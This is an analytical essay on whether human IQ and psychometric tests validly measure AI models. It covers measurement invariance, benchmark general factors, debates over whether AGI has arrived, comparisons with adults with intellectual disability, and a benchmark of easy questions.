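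A model can get the same IQ as a person who has more of the trait being measured. Suppose a test has a vocabulary part and a matrix part (grids of shapes with one missing), each marked out of 20. In people, both parts have an intercept of 10 and a loading of 4, with the trait measured in standard deviations from the human mean. Ignoring noise, a person one standard deviation above the mean scores 14 on each part, or 28 in total, which the test's conversion table turns into an IQ of 115. Now suppose that all models score 18 on vocabulary because they saw so many dictionaries in training, while the matrix part works as it does in people. A model at the human mean on the trait scores 18 + 10 = 28, so it also gets an IQ of 115.

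| Trait level | IQ that matches the trait | Person's total | Person's IQ on the test | Model's total | Model's IQ on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 85 | 12 | 85 | 24 | 107.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 28 | 115 |
| +1 | 115 | 28 | 115 | 32 | 122.5 |
| +2 | 130 | 36 | 130 | 36 | 130 |

Both parts of the test give information about the person, but only the matrix part gives any about the model. The test scores the weakest model 22.5 points too high, scores the strongest correctly, and halves the differences between models. It also leads to bad predictions. The person and the model both have 28 points, but on a third test that works like the matrix part in both groups, the person should score 14 and the model 10.

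A psychologist who knew the intercepts and loadings for models could correct the problem by scoring the matrix part alone. Estimating those values would require answers from a sample of models. The example also assumes that models have the same trait as people.

### The argument against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers have not done this work for AI, so we should not read a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. The items may relate to the trait differently in models, as vocabulary does in the example, or the trait may not exist in models in the form the test assumes. They compare the second problem to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

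Sühr and colleagues' worked example comes from a personality test, not an IQ test. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading fell to 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item was almost as closely related to neuroticism (0.24). An earlier paper by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that either models do not have personality as psychologists define it in humans, or the tests measure something else in them.

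However, a hundred runs of GPT-4 are not much like a hundred people. The runs differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness, so there may be very little variation in any trait for the items to measure. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. If one person could fill in a questionnaire a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts, her answers probably wouldn't reproduce the five human personality factors either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute, but point out that the alternative, a representative sample of models, has no agreed definition.

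Personality items also differ from IQ items. A model can describe itself as inventive without being inventive, but it can't repeatedly pick the right answer to a new matrix puzzle without some way of solving it. The personality results are therefore weak evidence about IQ tests, but the burden of proof is the same. Anyone who says that a model has an IQ of 130 in the human sense is claiming that the items work alike in people and models, and needs to show it.

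### What is known about cognitive items

No published study appears to have estimated and compared loadings for people and models on the same IQ test, though several come close.

*Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) measured how closely success on each reasoning item tracked a test-taker's total score, which is similar to the item's loading. No language model's values matched the human values better than a random baseline did. The models also failed to predict how strongly items correlate with each other in people. These results count against invariance, but the models were much weaker than today's. On one type of item they were right 55% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people, and models that are often guessing will not show a clear pattern.

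*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam. This doesn't settle whether a score means the same thing in a person and a model, since a very able person would also find most of the exam easy. Invariance fails when the items that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for equally able models.

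*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It reports how ten models did on three adapted psychological tests, including a matrix test with one version in pictures and another in strings of characters. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles and 43% of the text puzzles, whereas the models did better on text than on pictures. If both versions measured one trait in the same way in both groups, a model at any level of that trait should do worse on the text version, as people do.

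Adding a second trait for reading images can restore invariance, but then a single score no longer describes the model. The comparison is also rough, because the text puzzles were not translations of the picture puzzles and only nine people took each text format.

The same study includes a working-memory task in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen a box already found empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so the hard part for them was remembering where they had looked. The models always had this record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 when working from images. It scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, struggle to use information they already have.

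The models date from 2025. GPT-5.6 has since done equally well with words and images on TrackingAI's offline puzzles, so the best models may no longer have this weakness. But in 2025, a score of 0.63 on this task would have meant poor memory in a person and poor use of images in GPT-5.

Invariance can fail among models too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard questions are for models in English and in other languages, after allowing for differences in overall ability. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, 48% of questions shifted significantly in difficulty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, 32% did, rising to 69% in Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. If translation alone has this effect, one can't assume invariance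 between models and people.

### A general factor among models

The best evidence that one score can summarise a model's ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The same pattern in people's test scores is the basis for *g*, but the correlations are stronger among models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took benchmark results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on a wide range of mental tests. A general factor explained about 66% of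 the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people's. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, with fewer duplicates removed, gave very similar results.

Ilić and Gignac use AGI in an unusual sense. They cite a proposal to define it as positive correlations between abilities, at any level of performance. By that definition, a population of very weak models could have AGI. A general factor shows that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but it doesn't measure how good any of them are.

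They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Krakauer describes their conclusion more firmly, saying that the factor reflects achievement. The tests make it hard to tell the two apart. For example, HellaSwag, one of the three tests of fluid reasoning, asks which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. A person may have to think about this, but a language model has been trained extensively to continue text.

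Krakauer found an even larger factor with fewer models. He compiled published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). A single component explained 90% of the variance. The small number of tests accounts for a little of the difference from people. If tests correlated at 0.475, a typical human value, the first component would explain 58% of the variance with five tests and 52% with twelve.

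He then left out GPQA Diamond and divided the models into periods.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the companies took the same approach until early 2024, building larger models and training them on more text. They then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. On this account, the general factor weakened as models became more capable.

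The last figure is weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. For other periods, he shuffled the scores to see how large the first component would be by chance. With the seven models of the third period, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty, and it would reach that level more often with only four models.

The earlier part of the decline is better supported. On the five-benchmark set, the first component fell from about 91% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. But Krakauer notes that models' scores bunch together near a benchmark's ceiling, which lowers its correlations with other benchmarks even if no company specialises. Samples this small make it hard to separate this effect from specialisation.

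A larger problem is that later models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on which of the five benchmarks is used. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would still correlate if scores on both rose every year. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend and analysed how much better or worse each model was than expected for its date. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, so the general factor isn't just a result of progress over time.

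Krakauer also reports signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. Once he removed that factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which a model that is better at one kind of task tends to be worse at another. But most of the effect is arithmetic. His first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average score. The remaining scores for each model must add up to roughly zero, and five such quantities have an average correlation of about −0.25 even without a trade-off. The correlations that stay positive, between MATH and GPQA Diamond and between GSM8K and HumanEval, are more informative.

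*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that one factor was not enough to describe the models' capabilities. The factors it found included reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Even so, scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, which implies that the first component explains at least 58% of the variance. The results of the different studies are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. Models differ mainly in overall strength, and researchers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter.

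### Why it may not be the human factor

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, and two populations can each have a strong one for unrelated reasons. If someone rated every mobile phone of the past fifteen years on its camera, battery, screen and speed, the ratings would correlate strongly, but the first component would mostly reflect the phone's year and price, not *g*.

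Models differ in size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored higher on the general factor, although the gains shrank as models grew. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlations between benchmarks may largely reflect the computing power used in training. Companies also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which could raise several scores at once. People differ for other reasons, including genes, health and schooling.

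The twelve tests in the 591-model study also leave out much of what human *g* covers. They don't measure spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, all of which a Wechsler test covers. The factor might look different if these were included, especially since many models' image scores have lagged far behind their text scores.

Researchers could still test whether the two factors are alike by giving the same broad set of tests to people and to many models and comparing the loadings. If the subtests that reflect *g* most strongly in people also had the highest loadings in models, that would be good evidence of a shared structure. Krakauer's results can't provide this evidence because his five loadings are nearly identical (0.44 to 0.46), which makes his factor little more than an average of the five scores.

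### Can all minds be ranked on one line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a line that runs from simple programs through humans to superintelligence. On their definition, a system is more generally intelligent if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so researchers who weight them differently might disagree about whether a model ranks above or below most people. Human performance isn't a neutral standard either, because it reflects the strengths of one species, which learns language easily but does mental arithmetic slowly.

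They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make. They accept that in humans, performance on IQ test puzzles may be correlated with a broader set of abilities, but see no reason to assume that the correlation holds in another kind of system.

Part of their argument is that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Among models, the correlations are strong on the benchmarks researchers have studied, which also weakens the objection about weights. Suppose one researcher gives triple weight to the first of five tests and another to the last. If the tests all correlate at 0.82, the average among eight of Krakauer's benchmarks, the two overall scores correlate at 0.98, and the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. If the tests correlated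 at 0.1, the overall scores would correlate at 0.78 and the choice would matter a good deal. So it is reasonable to rank models against each other on a single scale, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index.

Strong correlations between scores within each group don't imply that people and models can be ranked on the same scale. In the clinical tests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues ran in 2024, models that could process images typically scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal tests and at or below the 10th on visual ones. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, only about 1 person in 20,000 has such a profile. Whether these models ranked above or below an average person depended almost entirely on the weight given to the visual puzzles.

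Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore have a strong case against ranking people and models together, but a weaker one against ranking models alone, if they mean to rule that out. Their case would also weaken if models caught up in the areas where they lag. A model that beat nearly everyone at nearly everything would rank above people under any sensible weighting of abilities, even if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses were unfamiliar. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen as long as AI works so differently from a brain, but this is a prediction, and models' progress on visual puzzles since 2024 is some evidence against it.

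Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to failures. They argue that a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't prove that a system isn't intelligent, though critics often treat it as proof. Humans fall for optical illusions, they point out, and we don't regard this as a lack of general intelligence. That seems right for intelligence in their broad sense, but it is less helpful for AGI. If AGI means matching people on all cognitive tasks, failing one ordinary task is enough to rule it out, and if it means matching them on most, one such failure matters very little.

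### What a model's score predicts

An IQ score could be useful for models even if the test measures something different in them than in people, provided the score predicts how well they do other things. Employers use test scores this way without settling what *g* is.

Models' scores on one benchmark predict their scores on others, but much better for some pairs of benchmarks than for others. After removing the effect of release date, Krakauer found correlations among his five benchmarks ranging from 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, to 0.90, between GSM8K and HumanEval. Results on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, therefore accounted for about 81% of the variance in results on HumanEval's short programming tasks, but only 22% of the variance on GPQA Diamond. These values are approximate because the sample had only 19 models.

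There is less evidence about tests that resemble IQ tests. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on matrix, memory and card-sorting tests correlated positively with their scores on standard benchmarks, but that the tests also measured abilities the benchmarks miss. They tested ten models, so the size of the correlation is very uncertain. The result gives some support for using IQ-style puzzles as a quick guide to a model's general level. It doesn't show whether a model that scores 130 will do a particular job better than a person with the same score, or than a model that scores 115.

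Sühr and colleagues consider it circular to validate benchmarks by their correlations with one another. A new benchmark's correlation with older ones is evidence that it measures general intelligence only if the older ones do. A more convincing check would compare test scores with behaviour outside the test.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then set the models realistic tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotyped words that can affect hiring. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

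The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Models answered fairly consistently when an item was reworded, although less so when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on different questionnaires were also related to each other as theory and studies of people would predict. But the scores did not predict what the models did in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations. One plausible reason is that training models to reject openly prejudiced statements does less to change their word choice in a letter where nobody mentions prejudice.

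IQ-style scores may well predict a model's behaviour better than attitude questionnaires do, because a model can give the approved answer to a questionnaire without acting on it but can't fake a correct answer to a puzzle in that way. However, Jung and colleagues show that scores can fit together in the expected way and still be misleading about behaviour. The strong correlations between AI benchmarks are evidence only that the scores fit together.

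To study IQ-style tests properly, researchers would give unpublished puzzles to a few dozen models of similar age, then have the models do real work. Experts would grade the work without knowing which model produced it. The correlation between puzzle scores and grades could then be compared with the correlation between IQ and job performance in people, which researchers now estimate at 0.31. Without such a study, a company choosing a model for legal research would learn more by testing each candidate on twenty of the company's past cases than by comparing the models' IQ scores.

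## What the low end of the human distribution shows

About 1 person in 44 has an IQ below 70, and recent AI models have scored far above that on puzzle tests. People with scores in this range hold conversations, make friends and learn jobs. If they are generally intelligent, it may seem that a model that outscores them must be too. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

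1. People with IQ scores of about 50 to 70 are general intelligences.
2. This AI model has a higher IQ score than they do.
3. Anything with a higher IQ score than a general intelligence is also a general intelligence.
4. Therefore, this AI model is a general intelligence.

People who argue this way usually leave out the third premise. In a common version on internet forums, they use the average instead of the low end of the distribution. They argue that the latest models are smart because half of all people score below 100 and the models score above it.

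A program from 2003 is a counterexample to the third premise. Sanghi and Dowe, in *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests*, describe about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. The program handled a few common question formats, such as finding the next number in a series or the letters that complete two words. On other formats, its creators gave it the expected score of a random guesser. It scored above 100 on some tests, but it could only answer the kinds of question it was written for. A person with an IQ of 60 would have scored lower on those tests but could have held a conversation.

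Today's models do far more than answer a few types of puzzle. If that range of abilities is the evidence for general intelligence, their IQ scores add little to it.

### The claim that AGI is already here

The best-known published arguments that AGI has arrived rely on this wider evidence rather than on IQ. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They pointed to the range of topics, tasks and languages one model could handle, and to its ability to follow new instructions. They accepted that the models made up citations, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong, but noted that people often have flaws too. They expected later generations to recognise these models as the first true examples of AGI.

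The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes a similar case by comparing language models with earlier landmark AI systems. Those systems each had a single purpose, such as playing the board game Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). Language models can do many things that nobody specifically built them to do, and Sloan concludes that "generality has been achieved".

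Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued for the same conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature. According to the notes in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they start by assuming that "humans have general intelligence" and that it comes in degrees. They think many people hold AI to a standard they would not apply to each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is "straightforward" when comparisons are fair and free of bias towards human ways of thinking.

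This argument uses the low tail better than the IQ argument does. If a person who struggles with fractions is generally intelligent, a critic can't deny that a model is generally intelligent merely because it struggles with something. Chen and colleagues also object to critics who predict that AI will fail just beyond its latest achievement, then move the line when it succeeds. The objection is fair, but it applies only to critics who keep changing their standard, not to someone who has asked since 2005 for a machine that can learn an ordinary job. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed roughly that standard that year in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wrote that human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for, and he favoured building systems that could learn jobs as people do.

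*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". General intelligence may mean the flexible ability that nearly everyone has to some degree, while some definitions of AGI take a well-educated adult as the standard. An adult with an IQ of 60 has general intelligence but doesn't match a well-educated adult on most cognitive tasks. The first premise is therefore true of general intelligence but false of AGI in this demanding sense, so it can't support a conclusion about AGI in that sense.

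Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, recalls earlier AI predictions that failed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. This history is a reason to examine claims of AGI closely, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is generally intelligent. To judge that, we need to know what people with low IQ scores can do and whether the model can do it.

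### How clinicians define intellectual disability

A low IQ score is not a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR (2022), sets three conditions for intellectual disability:

- limited intellectual functioning, which clinicians confirm with an individual test and which usually means a score of about 70 or below
- limited adaptive functioning, meaning difficulty with the conceptual, social or practical demands of daily life
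- onset during childhood or adolescence.

The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities uses similar conditions and requires onset before the age of 22.

The manual allows five points of measurement error around 70, so a score between 65 and 75 can meet the first condition. It grades the severity of a disability as mild, moderate, severe or profound by adaptive functioning rather than IQ, because adaptive functioning determines how much support a person needs and because IQ scores are less valid at the low end of the range.

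About 23 people in 1,000 score below 70, but a meta-analysis of 52 population studies (Maulik et al., 2011) found that about 10 in 1,000 have an intellectual disability. The studies used different definitions and some will have missed people, but much of the gap probably exists because a diagnosis also requires a serious limitation in adaptive functioning. Many adults with scores in the sixties work, pay rent and raise children without help from disability services, and a clinician would find no such limitation. Some were diagnosed at school, where the work resembles an IQ test, and no longer meet the definition as adults.

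At very low IQs, there are more people than the normal curve implies. The curve puts about 0.4 people in 1,000 below an IQ of 50. Roeleveld, Zielhuis and Gabreëls (1997) reviewed surveys of school-age children and found about 3.8 in 1,000, roughly nine times as many. The excess comes from causes with large effects, such as Down syndrome, rare mutations and brain injury around birth. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares such causes to breaking a random part of a machine, which often makes the machine work worse.

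Reichenberg and colleagues (2016) studied more than a million pairs of siblings and found evidence that mild and severe intellectual disability have different causes. The genetic and environmental influences on mild disability were much the same as those on IQ differences among everyone else, but this was not true of severe disability, defined as the lowest 0.5% of scores. An adult with an IQ of 65 is therefore usually at the low end of ordinary human variation, while an adult with an IQ of 35 more often has a disability caused by a specific condition.

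Tests are also least precise at the low end, because they have floors and their norm samples include few low scorers. A person who gets an IQ of 50 on a test whose lowest possible score is 50 might have scored 48 or 30 on one with easier questions. Saying that a model is "80 points above" such a person gives a false impression of accuracy.

### What adults with scores of about 50 to 70 do

Most adults in this range who are diagnosed with an intellectual disability have a mild one. According to the DSM-5-TR, they usually wash, dress and feed themselves as other adults do. They have more trouble with reading, arithmetic, time and money, and their conversation tends to be more concrete. Many need help with banking, complicated journeys, and medical or legal decisions. According to an earlier edition of the manual, by their late teens they can reach up to about a sixth-grade level in school subjects,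 the level of a twelve-year-old in the United States.

For *The Cloak of Competence* (1967), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton studied how 48 adults managed after leaving a hospital in California. Most had IQs in the fifties to seventies. They had found homes, jobs and often spouses, and they worked hard to hide their past. Many could not read well or handle money, and most relied on someone Edgerton called a benefactor, such as a husband, landlady or employer, who dealt with bills and forms. When he and his colleagues found some of them again about twenty years later, they depended on benefactors less than before and had kept learning from ordinary life well into middle age.

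People with more severe disabilities can learn skilled work too. Gold (1972) taught 64 people with moderate or severe intellectual disability to assemble a bicycle brake with 15 parts, then a different one with 24. He showed them what to do, let them practise and corrected their mistakes. What they learned on the first brake helped them with the second, and when he retested most of them a year later, they had kept much of the skill. Many professionals had thought such work was beyond them, and a test of vocabulary and puzzles would have given those professionals no reason to think otherwise.

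In a national survey in the United States, Siperstein, Parker and Drascher (2013) found that 34% of working-age adults with intellectual disability had a job, and only about half of those jobs were in ordinary competitive employment. These figures cover all levels of severity. They also reflect employers' prejudice, poor transport and the risk of losing benefits, so they are not a good measure of what people can do.

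### The same abilities in AI models

Current models are far ahead on the conceptual side of adaptive functioning. They read difficult texts, write clearly in many languages and solve mathematics problems that very few adults can solve. An adult with an IQ of 60 who asked a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office would probably get a good explanation. On these tasks, the model is clearly the more able of the two.

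An adult with a mild intellectual disability remembers from one day to the next who her colleagues are, what annoyed her supervisor last week and where she left her coat, whereas a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Software can store notes and insert them into later conversations, which works well for facts such as a user's name or job but less well for things nobody thought to write down. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new information over the long term. They regard notes and very long inputs as ways of covering up the gap. Both models are now old, and a developer would reply that a system with good notes can do the same work. That may be enough for many office tasks, although a person relying on notes alone would be at a disadvantage in most jobs.

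Learning on the job depends on this kind of memory. Gold's trainees got better by doing the task and kept the skill a year later. A model can pick up a new procedure within a conversation, often from a single example and much faster than a person, but using the model doesn't normally change its parameters. If it learns to avoid a mistake on Monday, it can make the same mistake on Tuesday unless someone has saved the correction. Developers can train the next version on such corrections, which helps every user at once, but the model in use doesn't normally build up experience as an employee does.

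A language model has no body, so physical tasks require a robot and a model that can control it. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry earned about 26% of the available credit. Robots may have improved considerably since then. Most adults with a mild intellectual disability do housework every day in real kitchens, and they can usually adapt when items have been moved.

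Another relevant ability is the social one of working out what somebody wants. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had extreme difficulty telling what the user had asked for. He called this high intelligence and low wisdom. This is one writer's impression of one model, and he says earlier models seemed to have got past the problem. People with intellectual disability can also misread social situations, and some are easily led. A model may well be better than they are at interpreting a carefully worded request, but a person with intellectual disability who has worked in the same café for two years knows what her manager means by "the usual".

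No clinician could combine all this into one adaptive functioning score for a model, because the standard scales cover tasks such as dressing and crossing roads, and their norms come from people. Still, adults with low IQ scores have several abilities that the models lack or have only with help from other software, and the IQ comparison includes none of these abilities.

### Generality without high scores

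The low tail supports the conclusion that general intelligence doesn't require high IQ scores. Edgerton's former patients could deal with a new landlord or a broken stove despite scoring in the bottom few per cent. A definition that requires expert performance at everything would exclude them and nearly everyone else, including experts, since a good surgeon is rarely also a good translator.

Even a standard of average performance at everything excludes most people. Suppose that we measure n abilities, each with a normal distribution, and that every pair correlates at 0.5, which is roughly what researchers find for mental tests. The share of people who are above average in all of them is

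1 / (n + 1)

With ten abilities, 1 person in 11 is at or above average on all of them. A critic who says a model isn't generally intelligent because it is below the human average on one of the ten has set a standard that more than 90% of people fail.

But we know the argument's first premise, that people with low IQ scores are generally intelligent, from watching them talk, plan, learn and adapt. Their scores show that they are slower than others at certain puzzles. A model that outscores them has done better at something they are bad at, and may still lack the abilities that made us call them generally intelligent. IQ tests barely sample those abilities, so somebody has to check each one in a machine.

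One could object that some people lack these abilities too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He scored 112 on an IQ test two years later, and nobody doubted that he was intelligent. Many people with severe paralysis cannot do housework. If a person can be intelligent without long-term memory or physical action, it seems unfair to require them of a machine.

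This is a good objection to treating any single ability as essential, but it is weaker when a system lacks several abilities at once. Molaison still had 27 years of memories from before the operation and could learn new movements with practice, though he did not remember practising. He also needed care for the rest of his life. AGI in the usual sense requires matching people across most jobs, which Molaison could not have done, although he was generally intelligent. A model with the same limitation might also be a general intelligence and still fall short of AGI.

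The argument also fails if we extend it to lower levels of human performance. AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks extends to the bottom of the scale, since some people in a coma will fail at almost any cognitive task, and there are people at every level between them and world champions. If outscoring at least one living person were enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a pocket calculator would qualify. A lower human standard is easier for a machine to pass, so we learn less when one does.

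### When a model fails an easy task

Anyone who accepts the first premise of the low-tail argument must reject a common argument in the opposite direction, at least when it relies on a single task. Critics of AI often find a task that most people can do without thinking, show that a model fails it, and conclude that the model isn't generally intelligent. But many adults with intellectual disability can't reliably tell the time or count their change, which most people find easy. If failing an easy task disproved general intelligence, these adults would not have it.

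People of every ability also fail easy tasks when they aren't paying attention. Sarah Constantin discusses this in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), an essay about OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. The model's text looked normal to her when she skimmed it, and she noticed the contradictions only when she read closely. She suggests that much of what people say and write comes from similar pattern-matching, with little reasoning.

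Constantin also describes interviewing job applicants who all seemed bright. Most of them could not solve a simple mathematics problem, and those who could had not seemed any brighter in conversation. She had also read blogs by people with intellectual disability and found them as funny, creative and relatable as anyone else's. These are anecdotes, and people who keep blogs are unlikely to be typical of people with a diagnosis. But for the comparison with AI, they suggest that people with low scores can have verbal and social abilities that the tests miss, and that fluent writing is weak evidence of the reasoning that the tests measure.

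Someone who skims a page and misses an obvious contradiction could still find it by rereading the page carefully. To judge whether a model that fails a task likewise has the ability to do it, we need to know whether the model succeeds on other attempts and whether it does better with more time to reason.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, provides evidence on both points. It was designed to measure whether models answer elementary questions correctly every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

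The researchers chose the original questions partly by testing them on models. In May and June 2026, they gave each candidate question four times to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expert knowledge and surprising for a leading model to fail. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, used a stricter filter that rejected any question a leading AI model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026).

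A filter like this is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, just as a list of a driver's accidents would exaggerate how badly she drives. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months. Google is also offering prizes for everyday questions that models still get wrong, so later versions of the exam may have the same bias.

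Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. They report the share of questions a model gets right on one attempt, and a stricter measure that counts a family of four questions only if the model answers each one correctly on all four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for individual models and for people.

| Test-taker | Correct on one attempt | Families with all 16 answers correct |
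|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | – | 18.6% |
| Human raters | 90.8% | – |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure but 100% on a lenient one that gives credit when a model succeeds at least once in four attempts. Their failures were therefore mostly lapses on questions they could sometimes answer. In this respect, they resemble Constantin's careless reader more than someone who lacks the ability.

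GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster in a small number of question families, and it is almost perfectly reliable on the rest. If it had the same 97.8% chance of answering every question correctly, independently of its other answers, it would get all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%. A user who knew which kinds of question caused trouble could avoid most of the errors.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common types as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. A model can often do the equivalent of rereading a page of text, but with pictures the problem seems to arise earlier, in what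 the model takes from the image, and thinking longer about a wrong count doesn't correct it.

This matters for work but is weak evidence against general intelligence. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, so a blind person would fail at least half of the exam without anyone doubting her intelligence. A small error rate can still be serious in practice because, as Rojas notes, it compounds over a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has only an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

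The human baseline is surprisingly low. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's comparable figure is 97.8%, so the best model made about a quarter as many mistakes as people did on questions that are supposedly easy for people and hard for models. If the 90.8% refers to the original questions, more than a third of them got one wrong answer from the four raters.

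There is no comparable human figure for the 92.4%. To get one, researchers would have to give people all four variants several times, and people would remember the earlier ones and get bored. Four raters are also far too few to represent adults in general, and people with intellectual disability would probably find many of the questions hard. An adult with an IQ of 60 might miscount the mugs more often than GPT-6.2 Astra does, but she could still wash them, remember which colleague takes sugar and learn to use the new coffee machine.

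## Which people the machine is compared with

As Aguilera Briones points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the claim that an AI system is "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets. Suppose that 5 of every 100 adults can write computer programs, and a model writes better programs than 2 of those 5. The model beats 97% of all adults, because the other 95 can't program, but it beats only 40% of programmers.

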